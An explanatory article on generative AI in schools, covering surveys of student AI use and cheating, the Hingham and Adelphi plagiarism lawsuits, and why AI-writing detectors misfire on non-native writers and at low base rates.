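# Generative AI in schools: plagiarism, accuracy, copyright and unequal access

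## Generative AI in schoolwork and what teachers worry about

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Most students use it through a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Google Gemini that responds to what they type or say. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and schools suddenly had to decide what to do about a free tool that could write a passable essay. Most American teenagers now use such tools for schoolwork.

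Much of the argument since then has been about academic integrity, the rule that students must hand in their own work for assessment and credit their sources. Plagiarism, which means presenting words or ideas taken from elsewhere as one's own, is the best-known way to break this rule, but not the only one.

### What a chatbot does with an assignment

*84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) shows how ordinary the problem is with the example of a teacher who asks for a paragraph explaining the theme of a short story. A student copies the instructions into a chatbot, which runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model breaks the instructions into small pieces of text, calculates which pieces are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the paragraph is complete, all within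 seconds. Because there is usually some chance in each pick, two students who paste in the same instructions will normally get different paragraphs. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, partly because a likely continuation is not always true.

Older plagiarism software checks whether strings of words in a student's essay also appear in a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student essays. It can find three sentences copied from an encyclopedia, for example, but a chatbot's paragraph usually has no earlier copy to match. Models do sometimes reproduce a well-known passage word for word, and the software can still catch that. AI detectors are separate products that estimate from the finished text whether AI wrote it. They make mistakes, both flagging human writing and missing AI writing.

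Now suppose the teacher adds a rule to the short-story homework that students may ask a chatbot what a literary term means but must do everything else alone. One student hands in the chatbot's paragraph under her own name. That is plagiarism, and would be even without the rule, because she hid where the words came from. A second student writes every sentence himself and then has the chatbot correct his grammar. The paragraph is still his, but the rule makes the help unauthorised. A third only asks the chatbot what "foreshadowing" means, which the rule permits.

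The teacher decides where to draw the line between the second student and the third. Another teacher might allow grammar correction. DeJager suggests that one assignment might bar AI, while another might allow it for brainstorming as long as students also submit their own notes and a final reflection. The same act can therefore be cheating in one classroom and good practice in another, which makes cheating hard to count.

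### How many students use it

In American surveys, the share of students using AI for schoolwork ranges from 54% to 84%. The highest figure comes from *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025), from the College Board, which runs the SAT and AP exams. Other figures are in *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center; and *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on young people's use of technology. *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (eSchool News, 2026) summarises RAND's main results.

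| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, in eSchool News | May and December 2025 | In December, over 1,000 students aged 12 to 29, including college students | Use of AI for homework | 48%, rising to 62% |
| Pew, in McClain and colleagues | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" One item was "Get help with schoolwork" | 54% |
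| Common Sense Media | 30 April to 14 May 2026 | 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Use of AI tools for schoolwork, in class or outside it | 70% |
| College Board, in Adair and colleagues | May 2025 | About 600 high school students | "How frequently do you use generative AI tools for schoolwork?" | 84% |

Most of the spread comes from what each organisation counted. The College Board's 84% includes students who answered "rarely". Across its four rounds in the first half of 2025, between 52% and 61% answered "often" or "sometimes", close to Pew's figure. The College Board also did not weight its sample to match the national population. Adair and colleagues warn that wording, samples and timing can all affect results like these.

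Common Sense Media asked about a wider range of software than Pew did. It defined an AI tool as any website or app that simulates human intelligence, and its list included writing assistants such as Grammarly. Among the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, which works out to about 48% of all teenagers. Common Sense Media also surveyed teenagers seven months after Pew, while use was growing, and it did not publish the question behind its 70% figure.

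RAND's headline figure combines schoolchildren with college students, whose use hardly changed during 2025, so the growth came from the younger groups. Among middle school students (roughly ages 11 to 14), use of AI for homework rose from 30% in May to 46% in December. Among high school students, it rose from 49% to 60% according to Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, or to 63% according to K-12 Dive.

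Pew's earlier results were 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024, but those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, as The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out. Part of the rise to 54% therefore comes from asking about every chatbot. Together, the surveys suggest that between half and 70% of American teenagers have used AI for schoolwork, and the share is probably still rising.

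Far fewer teenagers depend on chatbots for schoolwork. In Pew's survey, 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and the share was higher in poorer households and among Black and Hispanic teenagers. Another 21% said they did some of their schoolwork this way, and 23% said a little.

The uses of generative AI that students report depend partly on the options a survey offers. Britebound, a nonprofit that helps students plan for life after school, surveyed 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 in autumn 2025. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports that the most common use was finding answers to homework problems, at 61%, while 24% named drafting papers. High school students in RAND's survey most often chose brainstorming and getting better explanations of assignments, each at 37%.

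### What school staff report

DeJager, a school psychology researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, surveyed 303 educators and other school professionals in Wisconsin and another 132 elsewhere in the United States between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Academic dishonesty and plagiarism were the most common worries, named by about 65% of the Wisconsin group and 74% of those elsewhere. The samples are not nationally representative, and they include technology staff and counsellors as well as teachers, so the nine-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

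The same people also raised the difficulty of assessing learning when students use AI, a problem that would remain even if every student were honest. It concerned 47% of those who answered the question in Wisconsin and 53% nationally. A well-written paragraph on the theme of a story used to be reasonable evidence that the student had read the story and thought about it. As DeJager says, that evidence was always imperfect because parents and friends could help. But they were not available to every student, for every assignment, at any hour.

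In 2025, the consultancy Learning First analysed a much larger survey of almost 3,400 teachers and more than 750 school leaders in New South Wales, Australia. Information Age reported that about half of secondary teachers did not know how to prevent plagiarism or cheating with AI. Among teachers who said their students use AI, 80% in lower secondary and 73% in senior secondary said students use it to complete assessment tasks.

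Those last two percentages cover only teachers who reported student use of AI for schoolwork. According to Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use*, that was only about half of the state's secondary teachers. If the same share holds in the lower years, the 80% amounts to roughly two in five of all lower secondary teachers. The percentages also reflect what teachers believe students do, and teachers have limited ways to check. Just under half of teachers said they rely on their own judgement to decide whether a student cheated, and over a third use detection software. Some ask for evidence of how the student did the work, or question students about it in class.

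Principals seem to worry more, or at least more uniformly. When the College Board surveyed about 100 American high school principals in December 2024, all of them expressed concern about academic integrity, and 59% were "very concerned". The sample was small and included only schools that offer the College Board's own AP courses.

Staff in other places stressed harm to students' thinking more than cheating. In a BC Teachers' Federation (2026) survey of its members in British Columbia, Canada, more than 80% of respondents feared that students could become too dependent on AI or that it could harm their critical thinking. In England, the National Education Union's *State of education* survey found that 66% of secondary teachers and 28% of primary teachers said they had seen a decline in students' critical thinking. These are impressions, and teachers cannot easily separate the effect of AI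 from that of phones or the pandemic. In RAND's December survey, 67% of students also said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

Accuracy is another concern. New Zealand's Education Review Office, the government agency that evaluates schools, found schools struggling with the reliability of the tools. One American teacher interviewed in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) has students ask ChatGPT to describe an animal and its habitat, then check the answer against reliable sources.

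### Whether cheating has risen

Many teachers believe that students cheat more than they used to. Stanford University researchers could test this because they had surveyed American high school students before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In those earlier surveys, 60% to 70% of students admitted to cheating at least once in the previous month. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) reported that the share in 2023 was about the same or slightly lower. The fuller analysis, *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), compared answers from three high schools before and after the release and found cheating "relatively stable", with some differences between types of cheating.

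A follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), covered 4,354 students in six schools and again found no change in the overall pattern. Despite its publication date, it describes students around spring 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. These results are now out of date because chatbots were weaker then and fewer teenagers used them for school.

The newer evidence comes from Challenge Success, a nonprofit affiliated with Stanford's education school. In winter 2024, it began asking students how often they had used a chatbot as an unauthorised aid on a test, quiz or assignment. The nonprofit's *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (2026) reports that this behaviour had increased slightly by autumn 2025, when 6,499 students answered. Copying another student's homework had become a little less common, and working together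 when told to work alone had declined more. Most other kinds of cheating had not changed. The paper suggests that some students now ask a chatbot for what they used to get from a friend.

Surveys that rely on students to report their own cheating may miss some unauthorised AI use. The Stanford researchers keep their surveys anonymous and ask about specific acts instead of "do you cheat?", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. This helps with embarrassment more than confusion, because students can only admit to unauthorised use if they know what their teacher authorised. Only about a third of the students in RAND's survey said their school had a schoolwide rule. Only 45% of RAND's respondents thought that getting homework answers directly from AI was cheating, so some of the others may copy answers every week without reporting it.

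The monthly figure also doesn't show how often each student cheats. It counts students who cheated at least once, so it stays the same if those students go from one copied assignment a month to ten. Two brothers interviewed in Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It* describe something like this, with more students cheating on a wider range of work. Their account is anecdotal, but the monthly figure would miss much of what they describe.

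Pew's survey also found that 59% of teenagers think students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least "somewhat often". This figure is more alarming, but it measures teenagers' impressions of other students, not the cheating rate, and the question began "As far as you know". In a school of 1,000 students where 30 regularly cheat with AI and everyone has heard about it, all 1,000 could truthfully say that it happens often. The survey would then show 100%, although only 3% of students regularly cheat this way. Pew also let each teenager decide what counted as cheating, and it had no answers to the same question from before ChatGPT.

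Teenagers' own accounts are more direct evidence of how they use AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 25% of those who use AI for schoolwork, or about one in six of all teenagers, said they sometimes use its answers unchanged. The survey doesn't show whether their teachers allowed this.

These surveys are stronger evidence that students have changed how they cheat than that more of them are cheating. Cheating may still have become more common. RAND recorded its jump in the use of AI for homework during the second half of 2025, and the latest Challenge Success figures are from that autumn.

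### The four concerns

Teachers have four main worries about generative AI. Students may hand in work they did not do, so the teacher cannot tell what they have learned. Chatbots present false information, including invented sources, as fluently as true information. The legal status is unclear both for the textbook pages and student essays that people paste into chatbots and for the text that chatbots produce. Some students also have better tools, and better guidance on using them, than others.

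## A plagiarism dispute in court: Harris v. Adams, Hingham, Massachusetts

In December 2023, staff at Hingham High School, a public school near Boston, concluded that two students had cheated on a history project by pasting in text from an AI tool. One student's parents, Dale and Jennifer Harris, sued school staff and the town's school committee in September 2024. They asked the court to clear their son's disciplinary record and raise his course grade from a C-plus to a B. The law firm LCW describes Harris v. Adams as one of the first cases about disciplining students for AI use.

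Paul Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused the parents' request for immediate action on 20 November 2024. His 47-page *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) is the fullest account of the dispute and draws on written evidence and a hearing with three witnesses. It refers to the student only as RNH. The other student took no part in the lawsuit.

### The script and the teacher's evidence

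RNH was in his third year of high school and taking AP U.S. History. In September 2023, his teacher, Susan Petrie, set a project linked to National History Day, a student contest. Students researched a topic of their choice and presented it as a paper, website, documentary or performance. RNH and a partner chose to make a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

The pair submitted their draft script through Turnitin, a service that checks student work for copying and signs of AI writing. Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated. Petrie then checked the document with Revision History, a browser extension that shows how many edits students made, how long they spent writing and what they pasted in. Large parts of the script had been pasted in. Petrie testified that RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours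 in theirs.

She used two more tools, Draft Back and Chat Zero, and reported that both indicated AI use. Levenson calls both AI detection tools, but elsewhere in the ruling he describes Draft Back as a browser extension that captures students' work in Google documents. If that description is right, Draft Back was another source of editing history, and Chat Zero was the only extra detector.

The script's first footnote cited *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by Robert Lee, and the third cited *Muslim Pioneers* by "Jane Doe". Neither book exists. They were hallucinations, which are false statements or invented sources that a language model presents as fact. Petrie testified that she could not verify at least three of the listed books, and Levenson noticed what looked like more invented sources when he read the script. Some of the other sources were real. The script did not credit any AI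 tool.

Petrie showed RNH the Turnitin and Revision History results on 20 December 2023. The next day, RNH met Andrew Hoey, the district's director of social studies, who had checked the script separately and reached the same conclusion. According to Hoey, RNH admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text, to come up with ideas and create parts of the script. He said he had pasted its wording directly into the script. At another meeting that day, he described the prompt he had typed.

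Only the Turnitin flag and the Chat Zero result depended on a detector. A teacher could have checked the editing history, the pasted blocks, the nonexistent books and the missing credit without one. The Turnitin flag did prompt Petrie to investigate, but a footnote to a book by "Jane Doe", the usual American placeholder name, might have done the same.

Editing history is process evidence, a record of how someone made a piece of work. It can show that text arrived in blocks, but not where the blocks came from. A student who writes an essay in another program and pastes it in at the end leaves much the same trace as one who pastes in AI-generated text. RNH also had a partner, so his 52 minutes may not have covered all the work the pair did. The invented books are harder to explain innocently, because honest research doesn't produce a publisher and a date for a book that doesn't exist.

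RNH's admission settled the remaining doubt about where the text came from and meant the court never had to decide whether AI detectors are reliable. When the parents' lawyer questioned the detectors' accuracy at the hearing, Levenson answered that nobody disputed RNH's use of AI. The parents' own court papers acknowledged that the two students had used it, although only "to prepare the initial outline and research".

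### What the school had told students

The school's 2023–24 handbook had one paragraph on academic integrity, with no mention of AI. Its examples of cheating included "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment". It defined plagiarism as using or closely imitating another author's language and thoughts without permission and presenting them as one's own.

Students got more detailed guidance in English, which everyone at the school takes in all four years. RNH's English teacher covered academic integrity and AI in the first week of the school year, and RNH agreed that he was there. Under a one-page document for the lesson, students could not use AI on assignments unless a teacher explicitly allowed it, and they had to ask beforehand if they were unsure. They had to credit AI whenever they used it, even for ideas, and attach an appendix with the whole exchange and their reason for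 using the tool (procrastination was one of the suggested reasons).

RNH testified that he thought these rules applied only to English. The lesson slides gave this some support, because parts of them referred to the policy "for this class", although other parts covered schoolwork in general. The parents' lawyer questioned whether RNH had received a paper copy of the one-page document. The school answered that it had also shared the document online and given it to his parents at an evening event.

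The two sides also disagreed about the instructions for the history project. Petrie said she had let students use AI to brainstorm a topic, but not for the content of their notes, script or final project. RNH first testified that he did not remember any instructions about AI. He later said he believed Petrie had allowed it for certain parts, but he could not recall which.

Petrie's assignment sheet also linked to the National History Day rules, but RNH said the link had failed at least once when he tried it. His parents pointed out that the contest's rule book did not mention AI. A separate contest guidance document allowed students to use AI for brainstorming and finding sources, but not for writing a script. The parties disputed whether students could easily find the guidance.

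A student who had asked a chatbot to suggest some books could reasonably have claimed to be confused by all this. RNH's position was weaker because neither side described a version of the rules that let students paste in a script without crediting its source.

### The penalties

Hoey found that RNH had broken the handbook's rules by gaining an unfair advantage over students who did not use AI, using unauthorised technology and plagiarising. RNH received zeros for his notes, worth 20 points, and his draft script, worth 30. He could still earn all 100 points on the final project, but he had to start again alone with a new topic. Boston 25 News reported that, according to the lawsuit, the two students also had to avoid AI entirely and hand in handwritten note cards.

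RNH scored 65 on the new project and finished the year with a C-plus, which reflected both that score and the two zeros. The school calculated that he would have received a B-minus if Petrie had graded the original work on quality alone.

RNH also had to attend a Saturday detention. In March 2024, the school's chapter of the National Honor Society, which recognises high-achieving students, rejected him. It later let him reapply and admitted him on 8 October 2024.

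In *High School Can Discipline Student for Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, law professor Goldman called these consequences "pretty mild". RNH's parents had once seemed to accept most of them. His mother emailed Petrie in March 2024 that she and her husband had supported the school's five disciplinary actions, though they felt the fifth was "a bit much".

### The parents' arguments and the judge's answers

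The parents mainly argued that the school had severely punished RNH for something it had never expressly prohibited. Their lawyer, Peter Farrell, presented the case as a school's failure to keep up with technology. "We need to get with the times," he said in WBUR's *A Hingham high schooler was punished for using AI* (2024).

Levenson replied that the handbook clearly banned cheating and plagiarism, and that nobody claimed the school had authorised RNH to paste in uncredited text. The parents' lawyer had also conceded that RNH did not consult the handbook's definitions while working, so a gap in the wording could not have misled him. Courts have also long allowed schools to punish misconduct that no written rule specifically forbids. Levenson cited a 1986 Supreme Court decision that school rules "need not be as detailed as a criminal code".

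Severe punishments may be an exception. In Hasson v. Boothby, a 1970 Massachusetts case, a federal judge suggested that a severe penalty without a specific rule could sometimes be unconstitutional. Levenson noted that the parents had found no case in the following 54 years that extended this idea to bad grades or Saturday detentions. Whether a school could expel a student without a specific rule could be a harder question.

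The parents also pointed out that the school's next handbook, for 2024–25, expressly banned unauthorised AI use. Levenson considered this mostly irrelevant because schools can improve their rules without showing that the old ones were inadequate. He thought the older wording was enough to warn students against copying large amounts of AI text without credit.

Judge Levenson also did not accept that RNH had been confused. In June 2024, before the lawsuit, RNH had discussed the English lesson with Kathryn Roberts, the acting superintendent. She recorded him in her notes as saying, "It was an academic honesty point." RNH did not remember whether he had used those words, but Levenson found it likely that he had. The judge also thought that a student who sincerely believed he could use Grammarly's text would have cited Grammarly.

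The parents argued that copying from AI is not plagiarism because AI is not an "author" whose work anyone can steal. Levenson answered that nobody knows exactly who wrote the Bible, *Beowulf* or the works attributed to Homer, but students still cannot hand them in as their own. The school had also found two violations that did not depend on the meaning of "author". Goldman notes that AI authorship is seriously debated in copyright law, but he does not find the parents' argument credible in a dispute about academic honesty.

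The parents also claimed that cheating requires dishonest intent, much as many crimes require criminal intent. Levenson found no such requirement in the handbook. Even if there had been one, he thought Hoey had ample reason to conclude that RNH knew he was doing something wrong.

The school had to meet only a low legal standard to answer the complaint about unfair process. Under Goss v. Lopez, a 1975 Supreme Court case, a public school that suspends a student for ten days or less must tell the student the accusation and listen to the student's side. RNH received no suspension, but Levenson assumed for the sake of argument that the same protections applied. Staff had met him several times over two days, shown him the evidence and let him explain how he wrote the script. Hoey had also met his parents on 22 December.

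The parents' lawyer objected that staff had questioned RNH without his parents present and that the school offered no formal appeal. Levenson found no law that required the parents' presence or a formal appeal, and no evidence that staff had forced RNH to confess. The lawyer conceded that the school had not broken any established procedure.

This left the parents with a much harder claim to prove: that the school's conduct was outrageous enough to "shock the conscience". Courts apply this constitutional test strictly, and even unfairly harsh discipline usually doesn't meet it. Levenson saw no wrongdoing by the school. His reluctance to change a grade is typical of American judges. According to *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades* (Walsh, 2026), courts generally defer to schools on grades unless nonacademic factors played a part.

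The parents had a stronger argument about the honor society. They said that at least seven other students had become members despite violations of academic integrity, including one who had used AI. But the school showed that at least six of them were already members when they broke the rules, so their situation differed from RNH's. In Meyer (2024), *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*, Farrell said it was no coincidence that the school admitted RNH while the court was considering the case. The lawsuit may well have influenced the decision, but the school had already let RNH reapply in September, after it investigated his parents' complaint that staff had bullied him. The investigation did not substantiate the complaint.

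Levenson was much more sympathetic about college applications. RNH hoped to apply early to highly selective universities such as Stanford, and his parents feared that the C-plus would count against him and that he might have to disclose the detention. The school said it would not share the disciplinary record with colleges, but Levenson noted that this did not help if a college asked RNH directly. He also accepted that a lower grade could reduce RNH's chances of admission. A later win in court could not repair the damage, because no judge could determine whether a particular college would otherwise have admitted RNH, or order it to admit him.

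### How the lawsuit ended

The parents had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies before a trial to prevent harm that a final judgment could not undo. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers how likely the person asking for it is to win the case, whether that person faces irreparable harm, which side would suffer more from the decision and what would serve the public interest. The likelihood of winning matters most. Levenson thought the possible harm to RNH's college applications would probably have met the requirement of irreparable harm, but he refused the injunction because the parents were unlikely to win.

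The refusal was based on a prediction about the case and was not a final judgment. Farrell told Meyer that the case would continue and that discovery had not yet begun. Discovery is the stage when each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses.

The parents dropped the case less than three months later. In February 2025, Law360 (2025) reported that they had agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which means they cannot bring the same claims again. No trial took place, so Levenson's findings remained preliminary. His most important finding, that RNH had pasted in AI text, rested partly on what RNH had told the school.

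### A student who won

The closest later school case ended without a ruling. In November 2025, a student in Palo Alto, California, handed in an essay on *The Crucible*, and software reportedly flagged it as 76% AI. His teacher made him rewrite it and gave him 65 out of 100. His father, Takashi Kato, sued the school district in May 2026. The family said it had given the school drafts, notes, timestamps and revision history to show that the student wrote the essay. But they dropped the lawsuit on 2 September 2026, after the student had moved to another school, according to Cartwright's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*.

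The clearest student victory came at university level. Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, and belonged to a support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November 2024, he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him for a violation. Newby denied that AI had written it. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

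The university's academic integrity officer upheld the accusation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), New York State judge Marber threw out the university's finding against Newby on 28 January 2026 and ordered it to clear his record. After the university's decision, the professor had emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and had encouraged him to keep contesting the accusation. Marber thought this email undermined the case against Newby. Marber's other reasons were that the university had ignored the two other detector results, denied Newby the adviser its own rules promised, and had the same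 official who found him responsible handle his appeal.

Marber found that the university had no valid basis for its conclusion, but did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News went further, reporting that the court had found Newby did not use AI. The two favourable detector results could not prove that Newby wrote the essay either, since detectors can miss AI writing.

The main difference in the evidence is that RNH admitted pasting in AI text, while Newby consistently denied that AI wrote his essay. Hingham's staff also had an editing history and citations to nonexistent books. Marber mentioned no similar evidence in the Adelphi decision. The accusation there rested on a Turnitin score and the judgment of a professor who later seemed less certain.

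Grammarly came up in both cases. Newby's professor reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly but not AI. That is possible, because Grammarly can correct a student's sentences as well as write new ones. Using Grammarly therefore proves little without a record of what the student did with it. Hingham had such a record in the pasted blocks and RNH's description of his prompt.

The legal tests also differed. LCW points out that the Hingham ruling does not apply to private schools. RNH's parents had to show that a public school had violated the Constitution, while Newby only had to show that a private university had broken its own rules or acted without a rational basis. RNH would probably have lost under the New York test too, because Hingham's staff checked several kinds of evidence and heard his account before punishing him.

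## The 2023 Stanford test of AI detectors and what later tests found

AI detectors can give opposite results for the same essay, as they did with Orion Newby's at Adelphi. A teacher who uses one needs to know how often it flags human writing as AI (its false positive rate) and how often it misses AI writing.

In the best-known test, Stanford University researchers ran human-written essays through seven widely used detectors (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*). The detectors flagged most of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Some detectors have improved greatly since then, but the reasons for the result still matter.

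### How detectors work

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), by Hao of the testing organisation ETS, explains that most detectors learn from examples. Developers train a program to tell human essays from AI essays by giving it examples of both. Some programs use features that people have chosen, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. Others find their own patterns in the raw text, which makes them slightly more accurate but harder to explain. Their accuracy can also drop sharply on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

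Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The detector runs the finished text through a model and records how likely the model rated each word that the writer actually used. After "The dog chased the", for example, "cat" gets a fairly high probability and "accordion" a tiny one. For a text of N words, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the formula is:

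perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, and 100 if it gave every word one in a hundred. Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. A detector can treat that as a sign of AI, but people write predictable sentences too.

Some teachers ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay, a method Hao calls highly unreliable. A more promising method is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's text. Finding a watermark is good evidence that the text came from that model, but its absence proves little because the student may have used a model without one.

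### What the Stanford researchers found

Liang and colleagues ran the seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum. Chinese students had written the essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and only two essays passed every detector. For 88 essays by American eighth graders, aged about 13 or 14, the average false positive rate was about 5%.

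The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out the irony that using AI made the detectors more likely to classify the TOEFL essays as human-written.

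Perplexity explains much of this. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others, and the richer vocabulary raised perplexity. James Zou, the study's senior author, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words produce low perplexity, while "fancier" words make a text look more human. People writing in a second language often know fewer words and reuse familiar sentence patterns, so a detector that relies on predictability can mistake limited English for AI writing.

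The vocabulary experiment is stronger evidence for this explanation than the comparison between the Chinese and American students. Those two groups differed in age, essay topic and setting as well as first language, and any of these could have affected the results. The vocabulary experiment avoided most of these differences by rewording the same essays.

For schools, the main concern is English learners, students who are taught in English while still learning it. The TOEFL essays came from people preparing to study or work in English, so they are an imperfect guide to the writing of a 12-year-old who arrived in an American classroom last year. That student may well have a smaller vocabulary than the TOEFL writers, which would make the problem worse with this kind of detector.

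The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Liang and colleagues acknowledged both limits and said newer detectors might perform differently. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*. The 61.3% figure is outdated, and it would be wrong to quote it as the error rate of a detector that a school buys today.

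### The limit on any detector

Better software can reduce errors, but no detector can be perfect if a person and an AI could both have written the same text. Schnell, a researcher at the University of Michigan, shows why by imagining an ideal detector. It knows exactly how likely a person is to write each possible essay, and how likely an AI is to write it. It then attributes each essay to the more likely source. If half of all essays come from people and half from AI, the lowest possible average error is:

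½(1 − TV)

TV stands for total variation, a measure of how far apart human and AI writing are. It is half the sum, over all possible essays, of the gap between the probability that a person would write the essay and the probability that an AI would. If TV is 0, people and AI write identically, and a detector can do no better than chance. If TV is 1, no essay could have come from both, and the ideal detector never makes a mistake.

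Suppose, for example, that every essay is either plain or quirky, and that 30% of human essays and 90% of AI essays are plain. The gap is 0.6 for both kinds of essay, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 and the lowest possible average error is 20%. With no other information, the best a detector can do is label every plain essay as AI and every quirky essay as human. It then wrongly flags 30% of the human essays and misses 10% of the AI essays, an average of 20%.

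Only tests, not the formula, can show how much human and AI writing overlap, and the answer depends on the kind of writing. Longer essays usually give a detector more evidence, and Hao warns that accuracy drops sharply on short answers. Schnell also stresses that there is no single kind of human writing. A detector might separate AI text from graduate students' essays almost perfectly and still do badly on 12-year-olds' science reports.

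### How often a flag is right

Companies usually describe a detector's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written essays that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written essays that it does not flag. A teacher cannot work out from these figures alone how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of submitted essays that are AI-written.

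Schnell imagines running a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 essays. If AI wrote 1% of them, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 human essays. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. If AI wrote half of the essays, about 95% of the detector's flags are correct. The table adds a case between these two, using the same arithmetic.

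| Share of essays that AI wrote | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |

Teachers rarely know the base rate in their own classes, meaning the share of essays that AI wrote, and surveys only measure how many students use AI. If nobody in a class used AI, every flag is wrong. The base rate also depends on which essays a teacher checks, so flags will probably be more reliable for a teacher who checks only essays that already look suspicious than for one who checks everything.

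A lower false positive rate makes flags much more reliable when few students cheat. If the detector in Schnell's example wrongly flagged 0.1% of human essays instead of 5%, it would flag about 10 of the 9,900 human essays in the first row, and about 90% of its flags would be correct.

The percentage a teacher sees on screen is usually a different measure. Schnell explains that "98% AI-generated" could be an estimate of how many sentences look like AI, or a score that the company has converted into a percentage. Many people would read it as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Even a score meant as a probability would depend on how common AI writing was in the essays the company used to set it. Newby's 100% and 0% scores may have measured different things.

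### Newer detectors

The best commercial detectors now make very few false accusations, at least on the texts that researchers have tried. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2009 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram wrongly flagged one as AI-written, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such texts could be as high as 0.11%.

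Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged any of their 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

Published abstracts are very different from homework. The large test closest to student writing is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which studied applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero and Pangram labelled as AI-written between 0.0% and 0.3% of the essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, which they used for their main results, but Pangram's false positive rate was similarly low.

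Those rates count only the strictest labels, but both detectors can also label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. When Isley and colleagues included those labels, the false positive rate for individual essays rose as high as 2.8%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the chance of having at least one falsely flagged was higher. Among people who applied in one year before ChatGPT was available, 11.9% had at least one essay that Pangram labeled "AI" or "mixed". The risk builds up in the same way for a student who hands in dozens of essays a year.

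Small error rates also add up across a school system. If students in a large district handed in a million honest essays a year, a false positive rate of 0.02% would produce about 200 false accusations, and a rate of 1% would produce 10,000.

Checking an essay with several detectors can increase the risk of wrongly flagging human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno built 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. When they counted an abstract as suspicious if any of the 23 flagged it, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A teacher who tries one website after another until one flags the essay runs the same risk. A 0% score can be just as misleading if a student kept trying detectors until one gave that result.

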